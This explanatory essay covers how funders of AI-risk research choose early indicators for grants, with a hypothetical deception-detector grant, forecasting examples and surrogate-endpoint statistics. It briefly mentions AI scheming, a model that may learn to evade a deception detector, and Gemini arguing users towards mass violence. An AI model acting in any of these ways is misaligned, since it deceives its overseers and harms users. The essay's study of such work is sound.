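# Leading Indicators for Research Grants Whose Impact Is Years Away

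## Why funders of AI-risk research rely on early signs

A leading indicator is an early, observable event or measure that people use to predict a result they cannot see yet. Economists watch building permits because construction follows some months later. Funders of research on AI risk (the chance that advanced AI systems cause harm on a very large scale, through misuse, accident or a loss of human control) have to decide whether to renew, expand or end a grant years before anyone could tell whether the work made AI safer. They therefore watch for papers, hires, use of the work by AI companies and citations in policy documents, and treat these as evidence of what will follow. Economists can eventually count the houses and check how well the permits predicted them, but funders of AI-risk research mostly cannot check their indicators this way, which is much of what makes their job difficult.

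### Who pays

A small number of philanthropies pay for much of this research. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. TNW, a technology news site, reports that it has given about $7 billion across all causes since 2014, nearly all of it from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Some grantees depend on it heavily. GovAI, a research centre for the governance of AI, reports that most of its funding so far has come from Open Philanthropy, and lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund among its other main backers. Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, which works largely with private donors, also influence where other donors give. According to *Forethought has room for more funding*, an appeal for the research group Forethought, both had endorsed the group and were pitching it to donors in their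 networks.

There are also smaller funders. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, lists five grants totalling a little over $1 million in *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026). AI developers also pay for some outside research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of over $10 million, started in late 2023 with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies.

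These sums may soon look modest. According to TNW, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees together hold roughly $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Paying out a tenth each year would mean around $37 billion across all causes, not only AI. Many of the new donors will have little experience of judging grants, and how much they can spend on scrutinizing AI companies will rise and fall with the value of those companies.

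### One grant, from money to risk

A hypothetical funder gives a small nonprofit $600,000 to employ two researchers for two years. They will build a classifier to detect deception in AI models. It reads the numbers a language model computes internally while producing an answer and scores how likely the answer is to be deceptive. Real portfolios contain similar projects. The Frontier Model Forum announced an AI Safety Fund cohort of 11 grantees that shared a little over $5 million. One of them, Apollo Research, is building monitors to detect "scheming" without access to the model's internals. Scheming means that an AI agent covertly pursues aims its overseers do not share.

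The grantee spends the money on salaries and computing time, and by month ten has released a paper and public code. These products are called *outputs*. They are easy to count and largely under the grantee's control, so they carry little information about anyone else.

In month sixteen, the safety team at an AI developer runs the detector on a model it is about to release and mentions this in the system card, the document a developer publishes about how it tested a model. This is *uptake*, documented use of the work by someone outside the project. Suppose the detector gives high scores on one family of questions, and the developer delays the release to retrain the model. The delay and the retraining are *outcomes*, changes in what people or institutions outside the grantee do. Uptake and outcomes often occur together, but a developer can also run the detector, publish the score and release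 the model on the planned date. There is then uptake, but very little else changes. A safety team can also read the paper and redesign its own tests without crediting it, in which case the outcome may be large but the funder has no record of it.

A grant's *impact* is the change in what the funder cares about, here the risk from AI, compared with the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened without the grant. If the developer's own staff would have built an equally good detector a year later, the grant bought one year of extra protection. If another philanthropy would have paid the same two researchers, the grant bought roughly nothing, apart from freeing that philanthropy's money for something else. A grant can even increase the risk. A developer that retrains a model until the detector stops reacting may have removed the deception, or may have produced a model whose deception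 the detector misses. In the second case the risk has gone up, but the developer's use of the detector looks the same in the system card.

Even when a grant is followed by a clear result, funders may have to guess what would have happened without it. Founders Pledge reports that FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tested whether AI models would try to talk users into harmful beliefs. It found that Google's Gemini would argue people towards endorsing mass violence, while refusing the same request when someone made it directly. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own manipulation evaluations and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. That result is unusually clear, though the account comes from a funder describing its own grantee. But Founders Pledge also describes Google as the only major lab that tracks manipulation as a formal capability in its published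 safety framework, so Google was the lab most likely to have built such evaluations anyway, perhaps later or less well. The effect of FAR.AI's work depends mainly on how much later that would have been, which nobody can check.

Any of these events, whether the paper, the code release or the line in the system card, becomes a *leading indicator* once the funder uses it to predict impact. Events nearer the end of the chain are usually better evidence, but they come later.

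### Why the last step is out of sight

The delay is the most obvious obstacle, and the best-known measurements of it come from biomedicine. A 2011 review by Morris, Wooding and Grant in the *Journal of the Royal Society of Medicine* found 23 papers that measured the time between health research and its use. Several estimated an average of 17 years from research to practice. But they measured between different points in the process, and the reviewers considered few of the studies comparable, so the figure is best taken as an order of magnitude. Even so, a funder on a two-year cycle would face eight renewal decisions in 17 years.

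Software can be adopted faster than medicine. A developer can download a detector the week it appears, without a clinical trial, and Google changed a product in response to FAR.AI without waiting for a literature to mature. For AI-risk research, the long wait tends to come later, between use and any effect on risk. The hypothetical detector reduces risk only when it stops a developer from deploying a dangerously deceptive model. The need for that might arise in three years or fifteen, or never, and by then the detector may no longer work on the models in use.

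Waiting would not solve the problem either, because even an excellent grant may leave almost no evidence that it prevented a disaster. A funder of bednets can look up malaria rates in the districts it served and learn over time which grants worked. A funder of AI-risk research has no steady run of cases to count. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe over the next twenty years is 5% without the grant and 4.99% with it. If the catastrophe would kill ten million people, the grant saves 1,000 lives in expectation, at $600 each, which is usually cheaper than saving lives with bednets. The probability of twenty years without a catastrophe is 95.00% without the grant and 95.01% with it, so seeing those years pass safely should raise the odds that the grant helped by only about one part in ten thousand. A catastrophe would lower those odds by about one part in five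 hundred.

Even years later, it can be hard to tell whether a grant to protect an institution worked. Founders Pledge gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, partly to defend the country's AI Security Institute against waning political support. If the institute still exists in five years, the grant may have helped, or the institute may never have been in serious danger.

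Credit is hard to divide as well. By the time a developer retrains the invented model, its staff may have read a dozen papers on deception, heard from a government institute and run their own tests. Policy work involves even more groups. Future Matters, a Berlin-based nonprofit, runs coordination groups that span roughly 130 organisations working on AI policy and biosecurity. If a law passes after forty of them have lobbied for it, each can truthfully say it contributed, but the credit they claim will add up to far more than one law. Some of the most effective groups may stay silent because they rely on officials' trust and can lose it by claiming credit in public.

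The results of grants are also uneven. In a 2016 essay on "hits-based giving", Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, argued that a philanthropist should accept a high rate of failure for the sake of a few *hits*, the very large successes that produce most of a portfolio's impact. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* gives a historical example. In 1991 Ash Carter and colleagues wrote a report on the control of nuclear weapons in a disintegrating Soviet Union. The president of the Carnegie foundation arranged for them to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and Nunn later spoke of the report's "astounding effect" on him. That same year the senators introduced a bill, drafted with Carter's help, which paid for former Soviet states to decommission their stockpiles. Open Philanthropy counts the weapons dismantled through 2013, more than two decades after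 the briefing.

On the day of that briefing, an observer would have seen only a report and a meeting, which many forgotten projects have also produced. Even with hindsight, the report's final impact has to be inferred. Inspectors can count dismantled weapons but not the thefts and launches that did not happen, and the two senators might have arrived at a similar bill without Carter.

When impact is spread unevenly among grants, ending a strong grant can do far more harm than renewing a weak one. Imagine a portfolio of twenty grants the size of the invented one, in which one is worth 1,000 units of risk reduction and the other nineteen are worth 10 each. Renewing a weak grant wastes a twentieth of the budget, while ending the strong one loses 84% of the portfolio's value. A funder who expects impact to be this uneven should be slow to drop a grant merely because its early signs are thin, and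 should highly value any sign that separates the strong grant from the rest. How uneven impact is in AI-risk research is unknown, because finding out would require measuring the impact of the grants.

### What the funder has to decide

The funder still has to decide around month twenty of the invented grant, because the two researchers need to know by then whether to look for other jobs.

The funder can renew the grant at the same level. That choice depends on whether two more years of this work would be a better use of $600,000 than the best alternative, and past results matter only as evidence about those two years. A detector that worked well may be a poor candidate for renewal if three developers now maintain it themselves, and one that failed may be a good candidate if the researchers now understand why.

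A funder that expands a grant has to make a different judgement, that more money would produce more work of the same kind. A strong paper by two people is weak evidence about what a team of eight would do. Funders do take this risk. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists $8.5 million from Coefficient Giving in April 2025 and about $22.7 million in October 2026, with smaller grants in between for a data-centre tracker and for computing.

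A funder can respond to early signs by ending the grant. Or it can consider the decision about that grant settled and use the signs to review its own judgment, asking whether it expected a developer to use the method, how confident it was, and what it should change in its next grant to a similar team. This review is still useful after the money is spent and the researchers have moved on, but it is the easiest use to neglect because it has no deadline. The later section on milestones covers how renewal works, including what a funder should fix in advance.

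### How much donors know now

Many donors currently choose what to fund with very little evidence. Future Matters found in 2026 that 13 of 22 major "earning-to-give" donors (people who take well-paid jobs to donate much of the income) could not tell whether AI governance work achieves anything, including four of the six who worked at frontier AI companies.

The twenty-two donors are a small group of individuals with day jobs, and professional grantmakers at Coefficient Giving or Longview may know a good deal more. The question also concerned governance work, where results are less clear than for software that either detects deception or does not. Future Matters also has a stake in how donors see the field because it raises money there, including $301,600 from Founders Pledge in the first half of 2026. Still, the answers from the AI-company staff are hard to dismiss, because they work close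 to the people that much governance work tries to influence, and most of them could not see whether that work had any effect.

One of the two reasons donors give for asking so little of their grantees is the burden of reporting. For years foundations demanded long reports that almost nobody read. Advocates of "trust-based" philanthropy objected because they want funders to defer more to the organisations they support, and donors focused on cost-effectiveness objected because they would rather see staff time go to the work. The burden depends on how many funders ask and what they ask for. Two researchers have about 440 working days a year between them. If one funder wants half a day of reporting, that is around 0.1% of their time. If four funders each negotiate their own set of measures and each set takes ten days, reporting takes 9% of their time, which is a serious burden on a small team.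 So the objection is strong against uncoordinated or bespoke reporting, and much weaker against a few shared questions with short answers.

Funders also rely on early signs because the impact of this work is too hard to measure, for the reasons above. In governance, people who take AI risk seriously also disagree about whether, for instance, slowing AI development would make things better. No grantee's report can settle that, and a donor who funds a campaign for a slowdown is betting that it would. Earlier results are easier to check. With an email or two, a funder can find out whether the paper appeared, whether the code runs on a current model, and whether a developer used it and did anything differently afterwards.

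Donors have also been slow to check their own predictions, even where checking is feasible. GiveWell, a charity evaluator known for its detailed models of global health programmes, began systematically reviewing its past grants only in 2025. It found that some had done much better than it had modelled and some worse. Its programmes distribute countable goods to populations whose health others already track, whereas AI-risk funders have less data to start with. Donors currently examine results most closely for bednets, where the uncertainty is small, and least closely for AI research and advocacy, when they should do the reverse.

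## Choosing indicators before the money is sent

A group that tries eight things can report only the one that worked, so most grants will look good to a funder who chooses indicators after seeing the results. Jack Lewars, who runs Ultra Philanthropy, a firm that advises large donors, describes a milder case in *AI governance work needs much better monitoring*. One of his clients received a report that presented 20 policy recommendations as a success. When pressed, the grantee said that policymakers had at least partly implemented only 20% of them. Four out of twenty may be a good result, but the donor had never asked for that figure.

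### From the decision to the indicator

The funder starts by writing down the decision the indicators will inform and when it will be made. For the hypothetical detector grant, the funder will decide in month twenty whether to give another $600,000. The funder then asks which results would change its mind. If it would renew the grant regardless of the number of downloads, it should not ask for that number. The *Performance Monitoring Indicator Criteria Checklist* (2017), which the US foreign aid agency USAID wrote for its staff, starts with the same test, that an indicator has to be useful for a management decision.

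Next the funder draws the causal chain from the money to the risk and puts a rough probability on each link, assuming that the earlier links have held. For the detector, with made-up numbers:

- The team builds a detector that works on its own test questions: 90%.
- The detector also works on models that the team did not design it for: 50%.
- An AI developer runs it on a model before release: 30%.
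- The developer changes the model or the release because of the result: 20%.
- The change makes the model less deceptive, and does not merely teach it to pass the detector: 50%.

Multiplying these probabilities gives a 1.35% chance that the grant reduces risk by this route. When the funder learns that a link has held, it divides the overall chance by that link's probability. A working detector raises the chance only from 1.35% to 1.5%, because everyone expected the team to build one. If a developer later runs the detector, that step alone more than triples the chance. The unlikely links are therefore the most useful to track.

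The least likely link in this chain is the developer changing its plans. That would rarely happen by month twenty, and the developer might not disclose it. So the funder instead tracks the least likely link that it can observe in time, which is a developer running the detector at all.

Drawing the chain can also reveal a problem that no indicator will solve, such as the dispute over whether slowing AI development would help. Open Philanthropy calls this "sign uncertainty", meaning that reaching a goal could be good or bad for society in the long run, and often gives such goals low priority because of it.

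### Wording that a stranger could score

Two people who independently judge an indicator from the same evidence should reach the same verdict. USAID calls this reliability, and it is easy to overlook. In the comments on *EA Infrastructure Fund May 2021 grant recommendations* (2021), a reader praised one grantmaker for publishing a prediction that relied on expert opinion, but pointed out that it did not say how many experts the fund would ask. The reader's own forecast would have been very different for three experts than for twenty.

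Counting rules matter as much as definitions. ControlAI, which campaigns among parliamentarians about AI risk, claims more than 125 supporters in the UK and more than 30 in Canada. FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* used a stricter rule, under which only sitting members listed by name would count. It put the total for all the countries it covered at 120 to 130. Both numbers are honest, but a target of 250 supporters means something different under each rule, so the target has to include the rule.

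FutureSearch, which sells a forecasting tool, needed wording that would suit 18 very different AI safety proposals. It asked whether, by the end of 2028, a named outside actor would "take a costly action, documented in public records" that relied on the project's new work. It then specified the actor and the action for each proposal. For Transluce, which builds tools for inspecting AI systems, two AI developers or government institutes would have to document their use of its tools in official model evaluations. Passing citations did not count. FutureSearch left out projects that the wording did not fit, such as shared community spaces. A funder that uses one template for its whole portfolio will also find that some projects don't fit it.

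Both sides then agree to the final wording in writing before any money is sent. Lewars notes that renegotiating a grant's goals after payment is harder and sometimes unfair. The document should list every target, including the unlikely ones, so that the failures stay visible alongside the successes. He argues that needing only one success in eight is fine if both sides knew that at the start.

He also treats a grantee's refusal to agree to clear indicators as a serious warning. That seems too harsh for early-stage research, since funders also hesitate to specify outcomes in advance. In *Do the LTFF fund managers make forecasts about potential outcomes of grants?*, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund thought forecasts might make sense for some larger grants, where the main uncertainties are easy to turn into a question. A grantee who says indicators are hard to word may be right, but it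 is more worrying if they say the work is too special for anyone to track.

### Five tests for comparing candidates

A grant usually has several possible indicators, and the choice among them depends on five things: how close the measured event is to the impact, how long it takes to appear, how easily someone could produce it without making real progress, how much of it the funder can credit to the grant, and how much it costs to collect.

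An indicator can be close to the intended impact and still mislead. A comment below Lewars's article describes an organisation that had placed someone in the US government and reported that this person had written a memo on an AI safety decision for the National Security Council. The memo had reached the right people, but about a week before the organisation's report, the administration had ignored its advice and done the exact opposite.

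An otherwise excellent indicator may be unusable because it takes too long to appear. GPAI Policy Lab wants to build tools that prove how a developer trained a model. FutureSearch expected usable prototypes between late 2027 and mid-2028 if the project received its full $2.47 million, which left little time for anyone to adopt them before the end of 2028. The tight schedule was one of the two main reasons it forecast only a 27% chance of adoption. Successful grants can also take years to show results. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), a $143,000 grant in August 2023 helped start the research group Timaeus, which later merged into a larger nonprofit, Resolution, that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Even that funding shows only that another funder judged the work promising.

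The cost of producing a sign without the substance depends mostly on who pays it. A grantee can arrange a meeting in a morning. A developer that postpones a release loses money, and is unlikely to do that as a favour. This is the reason for the words "costly action" in FutureSearch's question. (What grantees do when they set out to satisfy a measure comes up in a later section.)

To judge how much credit a grant deserves, the funder compares the chance of the event with the grant and without it. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, by a FutureSearch employee, gives both figures for all 18 proposals. For ControlAI, a donor's $1 million raised the forecast chance of 250 listed parliamentarians from 39% to 70%. For the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism on AI, full funding raised the forecast chance of two citations in official proceedings only from 78% to 81%, so a donor who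 saw Tarbell hit its target would learn almost nothing about the donation's effect. An event that happens around the time of a grant may also have little to do with it. Founders Pledge reports that CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, adopted a data standard built by the EvalEval Coalition. But the $63,000 that Founders Pledge gave the coalition pays for a public dashboard, so the adoption is good evidence of the team's ability but weak evidence of what the grant achieved.

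FutureSearch's numbers are rough. Its forecaster is an AI system that did not contact the applicants, none of the outcomes will be known until the end of 2028, and the company is advertising a product. When the company gave three of the same questions to a general-purpose AI agent, the agent put ControlAI's chance without the donation at 55%, compared with FutureSearch's 39%, partly because it accepted the group's own count of supporters. That 16-point gap is larger than the forecast effect of full funding for most of the 18 proposals. A difference as small as 10 points versus 13 is therefore not meaningful, though the difference between 31 for ControlAI and 3 for Tarbell may be.

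Collecting data for an indicator can be cheap. FutureSearch spent $57 on its 54 scenarios, and Lewars finds it surprisingly effective to phone congressional staff and ask how influential a group was. According to USAID guidance, managers need data much better than a guess but rarely need laboratory precision. However, a cheap indicator can still measure the wrong thing. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* found that many developers and institutes already use Transluce's tools privately, while the indicator counted only use that they documented in public. Full funding raised the forecast for this indicator from 21% to just 31%, largely because developers seldom name such tools. A funder could learn about private use by emailing a developer's safety team, if the team trusts the funder enough to answer.

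No candidate passes all five tests, mainly because indicators closer to the final impact take longer to appear. In the detector's chain, the funder may see a working detector in month ten, but that raises the chance of reduced risk to only 1.5%. A successful test on unfamiliar models could come in month twelve and would raise the chance to 3%. If a developer runs the detector, perhaps in month eighteen, the chance rises to 10%. If a developer changes a release because of the result, it rises to 50%, but that may not happen until month thirty, ten months after the renewal decision.

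### A climate group's plan

Few AI governance groups publish plans of this sort, so the best worked example comes from climate policy. In 2025 Lewars's firm helped a US climate advocacy group write down its targets, with a probability for each.

| Target | Stated chance of success |
|---|---|
| Protect the Energy Department's loan subsidy and its other funding | 25% |
| Keep tax credits for advanced geothermal and nuclear power until at least 2029, with workable rules on foreign suppliers | 60% |
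| Pass the PROVE IT Act, on emissions intensity, in the 119th Congress (2025–26) | House 20%, Senate 30% |
| Pass a reworked carbon border charge in the 120th Congress (2027–28) | House 20%, Senate 25% |
| Pass an Energy Act with meaningful regulatory reform in 2027 | House 15%, Senate 30% |
| Pass such an act in 2029 | House 20%, Senate 30% |
| Pass a bipartisan permitting bill in the 119th Congress | 65% |
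| If that fails, lay the groundwork to pass one in the 120th, provided Democrats control the House | 75% |

As Lewars points out, the group could have promised "50 meetings with lawmakers" instead. It would almost certainly have kept that promise, since it controls its own diary, and the donor could have checked within months. But if the donor was already 98% sure that the meetings would take place, hearing that they did should barely change its view of the group. The count is useful mainly if it falls short, because a lobbying group that cannot get 50 meetings has a problem the donor would want to know about early.

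Anyone can check most of the lines in the plan against the congressional record, but a few need more work. People could dispute what counts as "meaningful" reform or "groundwork", and the plan doesn't make clear whether the 75% refers to laying the groundwork or to passing the bill. Several targets also fall due too late for a two-year grant. A donor deciding in mid-2027 would know the fate of the PROVE IT Act in the 119th Congress but not of the 2029 Energy Act. The biggest gap is that the plan doesn't estimate the bill's chances without this group, even though many others lobby Congress on permits for energy projects. If the bill had a 63% chance anyway, its passage would be very little evidence that the grant made a difference.

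The probabilities make it harder to overclaim. A fundraising brochure could have listed the same bills as things a donation would "enable", and a hopeful reader might have expected most of them to pass. The group instead gave the PROVE IT Act at most a 20% chance of getting through both chambers. The eleven percentages that do not depend on an earlier failure add up to 3.4, so the group expected three or four successes out of eleven. Lewars advises putting the question to programme staff, because fundraisers tend to be more optimistic.

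Percentages also make it easier to spot targets that are too low. When a project is 95% sure of meeting its indicators, Lewars looks harder at whether it is ambitious enough and whether the results would matter. Likely results can still matter, as in his example of a charity that is 85% confident of reaching 10,000 people with oral rehydration solution in a year. A grantee might also understate its chances to make success look impressive, but this would make its proposal look weaker than its rivals', so the temptations to understate and overstate partly cancel out. A single result is weak evidence of either, since a target with a 25% chance of being met is missed three times out of four. A later section explains how to score a set of forecasts.

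### How much work this makes for the grantee

Lewars thinks a plan with a handful of indicators should take a grantee about half a day. A commenter who works at a grantee organisation wrote that it usually takes longer, even for one funder, and becomes extremely time-consuming when several funders each negotiate their own indicators. Lewars replied that he had worked on the charity side too, and that reporting on the climate plan would take less than ten minutes because the grantee would only mark each indicator as passed or not passed. He conceded that most grantees then want to explain why they missed a target, and that he might be oversimplifying.

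The two of them are partly counting different work. Ten minutes is plausible for looking up votes in Congress, but it leaves out agreeing on the targets and gathering data that isn't already public. Lewars himself advises donors who give more than $1 million a year to hire a specialist, because the job involves negotiation and a fair amount of data collection. For a research grant, the explanations he treats as optional may be the most useful part of the report. A funder learns more from "The detector failed because newer models reason differently" than from "didn't pass".

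The commenter's point about several funders is stronger, and the proposed remedy was for major donors to share one vocabulary of indicators. Lewars agreed, and added that a funder can raise this with another funder more easily than a grantee can, because funders hold more power. There is some movement in this direction. *AI safety funder bulletin* describes Lightcone Commons, a scheme announced in 2026 with initial money from Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and others, which aims to make applying for and evaluating grants less time-consuming. A natural next step would be for funders to ask common questions after the grant.

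One funder may be deciding whether to renew a grant and another whether to triple the team, and they need different evidence. Lewars therefore goes too far when he says that the right plan should interest every funder equally. Funders could share three or four indicators, and each could add one of its own, which would also give them some protection if a shared indicator turned out to be poor.

### If transformative AI is two years away, or twenty

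How long a funder can wait for a sign that a grant is working depends on when it expects transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Forecasts made in 2026 vary widely. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. The next update included an extrapolation that put the automated coder in mid-2027, but one contributor gave it only a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030. These forecasts assume that nobody slows AI development.

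At the other end, the expert panel in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave a median forecast of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The definitions explain some of the gap. Lee (2026) notes in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the panel's AGI has to outperform the top tenth of professionals in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

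If transformative AI arrives in two years, it will arrive as the hypothetical grant ends. Renewing the grant in month twenty would pay for work that comes too late, so the funder should decide in month six whether to expand the project, redirect it or stop. The funder needs an indicator that is available by then, such as a first trial on a model that developers currently use, and has to accept weaker evidence because stronger evidence would arrive too late to matter. Citations in other papers would be nearly useless.

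With twenty years, the funder has time for nine more renewals, so it can correct a mistake at any of them and wait for signs closer to impact. But no developer will be using this detector in 2046, so adoption this year matters less than whether the method carries over to new kinds of models and whether other researchers can build on it.

Most funders are unsure how soon AGI will arrive, and their views may shift during a single grant. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, put AGI five to ten years away in December 2025 and two to three years away by October 2026. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) cautions that outlets disagree about his earlier figures. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone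 underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting world events, had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. This is a reason to lean towards earlier checks, though 18 months of fast progress cannot show when AGI will arrive.

An early check also protects the funder against being wrong about when AI will arrive. If AI turns out to be twenty years away, a trial run in month six will have taken the researchers only a few days. If it is two years away and the first real check comes in month eighteen, the funder has lost most of the time in which it could have acted. Testing the detector on unfamiliar models is useful in both cases, because it helps show whether developers should adopt the detector now and whether the method will last.

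### The indicators for the invented grant

The funder and the two researchers might sign the following table before the first payment. The numbers in this example are invented. The researchers estimate the chance of each event with the grant, and the funder estimates the chance without it.

| Indicator | Chance that the grant reduces risk, if this happens | Deadline | Can it happen without the substance? | Chance with grant / without | Cost of checking |
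|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team publishes a paper and code that detects deception on its own test questions | 1.5% | Month 10 | Easily: the team picks the questions | 90% / 15% | An hour |
| A tester chosen by the funder runs the code on two open models released after the grant began. It flags at least 80% of planted deceptive answers and at most 2% of honest ones | 3% | Month 12, with a trial run in month 6 | Hardly, if the tester keeps the questions secret | 45% / 5% | Two to four days' pay for the tester |
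| A safety team at one of five named developers confirms in writing that it ran the detector on a model before release | 10% | Month 18 | Possibly: a friend could run it once as a favour | 14% / 1% | Five emails |
| One of those developers confirms that it changed a model or a release because of the detector | 50% | Month 30 | Hardly: the change costs the developer money | 3% / under 1% | Five emails, which may go unanswered |

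The last deadline falls after the renewal decision, but the funder keeps that row so that it can check its own judgement later. In month twenty the developer's confirmation would be the strongest evidence, but there is only a 14% chance of having it by then, even if the researchers do everything they promised. Its absence should count only slightly against them, and the decision will usually rest on the independent test.

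The researchers also offered to give ten briefings to developers' staff. The funder left the briefings out of the table, because the researchers could give all ten whether or not the detector worked.

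## Testing whether an indicator tracks impact

In the table for the detector grant, the funder put the chance of reduced risk at 10% if a developer runs the detector. That number is a guess. The funder could estimate it better from past grants by checking how often developers used a team's work and how often impact followed. Even with those records, the funder could go wrong, because an indicator can rise and fall with impact across hundreds of projects and still be useless for judging what a grant changed. The standard example comes from heart medicine.

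### The CAST trial

People who have had a heart attack often have extra, irregular heartbeats, and those with many of them are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors gave such patients drugs that suppress the extra beats, expecting to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs did. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a trial-registry listing, 27 clinical centres began enrolling patients in June 1987. Doctors first gave the drugs openly to find the patients whose extra beats they suppressed. These patients were then randomly assigned a drug (encainide, flecainide or moricizine) or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which.

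Because of that first stage, the drugs had already improved the indicator in everyone who entered the main trial. In April 1989 the organisers stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many of the patients on them were dying. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that after ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about 37 more deaths than the placebo rate would have produced. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to control, caused two-thirds of all the deaths. The organisers also stopped the moricizine part of the trial early, in August 1991, again because of excess deaths.

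The correlation doctors had relied on was real, because a badly damaged heart tends both to produce extra beats and to fail. Counting the beats was therefore a good way to find patients in danger. But that did not mean removing the beats would remove the danger, and the drugs evidently did harm of their own. A funder makes the same mistake if it notices that AI developers mostly adopt the work of the best research groups and concludes that a grant that increases adoption must have increased impact.

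### What a surrogate has to do

Statisticians call a short-term measure that stands in for a long-term outcome a *surrogate*. In 1989 Ross Prentice proposed a condition that a surrogate should meet. Let W be 1 for people who receive the treatment and 0 for those who do not, S the surrogate, Y the final outcome, and X whatever was known about each person beforehand. The Prentice criterion is

W ⊥ Y | S, X

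which means that W and Y are independent once S and X are known. Put in probabilities, P(Y | S, X, W) = P(Y | S, X). Someone who already knows a patient's background and surrogate learns nothing more about the outcome from hearing whether the patient had the treatment. In CAST, two similar patients with the same number of extra beats should have been equally likely to die, whether they were taking flecainide or a placebo. The death rates make that very hard to believe.

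The criterion requires that two similar teams with the same indicator values have the same expected impact, even if only one of them got the grant. The grant's entire effect on risk must therefore pass through things the funder measures.

A treatment can also affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, an article on medical trials, describes a treatment with a deadly side effect that grows with its benefit, so the patients whose surrogate improves most are also harmed most and may live no longer than anyone else. Some AI safety work could have the same problem. A technique that makes models easier to steer also makes them more useful to paying customers, so developers might adopt it widely and release powerful models sooner. The funder's adoption indicator would then rise along with the risk.

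In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) used the term *surrogate paradox* for cases where a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, but the treatment still makes the outcome worse. They showed that this can happen even with surrogates that satisfy several strict formal definitions, so it does not require a hidden side effect.

Suppose, for example, that research teams produce zero, one or two sound papers, and that their work is worth 0, 10 or 11 points respectively, because the first paper contains most of what developers need. Without a grant, nearly every team writes one paper. The grant encourages riskier projects, so 60% of teams write two papers and 40% write none. The average rises from 1 paper to 1.2, but the average value falls from 10 points to 6.6, even though more papers always mean more value. The Prentice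 criterion holds, because all of the grant's effect goes through papers. A funder would get the right answer by converting each team's papers into expected value before averaging, because averaging the papers first ignores how they are spread among the teams.

### The surrogate index

Economists have turned that conversion into a general method. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, combine several short-term measures into a single prediction of the long-term outcome. Their method needs two sets of data:

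- In the experimental sample, researchers know who received the treatment, and they know each person's background and early results. They do not know the final outcome, because it has not happened yet.
- In the observational sample, which is usually older, researchers know the background, the early results and the final outcome. They do not need to know who received any treatment.

Researchers use the observational sample to estimate the expected final outcome Y for any combination of early results S and background X. This expected outcome, μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x], is the surrogate index. They then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment. The difference between the average for treated people and the average for the rest is their estimate of the long-term effect.

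The estimate is right if three assumptions hold:

- *Unconfoundedness*: among people with the same background, who gets the treatment has nothing to do with how well they would have done with or without it. In symbols, W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) | X in the experimental sample, where Y(1) is a person's outcome with the treatment and Y(0) the outcome without it. Assigning the treatment by lottery guarantees this.
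- *Surrogacy*: this is the Prentice criterion, applied to the whole set of early measures together. Several measures can satisfy it when no single one would.
- *Comparability*: the same early results and background lead to the same distribution of outcomes in both samples. In symbols, P ⊥ Y | S, X, where P records which sample a person belongs to.

In the simplest version, a linear regression on the observational sample gives each early measure a weight, γ. The recipe is then to multiply each weight by the treatment's effect on that measure, and add up the results:

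long-term effect = γ₁ × (effect on S₁) + γ₂ × (effect on S₂) + …

### How the index did when the answer was known

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s for people on welfare. In Riverside county, 4,405 people were randomly assigned to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Employment records covered nine years (36 quarters), over which the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers then set aside Riverside's later results and used data from 13,725 people in three other counties to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare receipts predict employment over nine years.

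With six quarters of early results, the index estimated an effect of 6.1 points, very close to the true figure. Assuming that the effect in the first six quarters would last gave 11.7 points, nearly twice the true figure, because the programme's early boost faded. The index corrected for this by using other counties' records to estimate how early employment related to outcomes over nine years. But with only one quarter of data, it estimated an effect of 1.1 points.

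The index estimate was also more precise. Its standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves an estimate from the truth, was 0.6 points, compared with 1.2 for the nine-year estimate. Athey and colleagues report a 35% reduction in their abstract, but these two figures imply about half. The index estimate is more precise because it leaves out ups and downs in people's later careers that have nothing to do with the programme.

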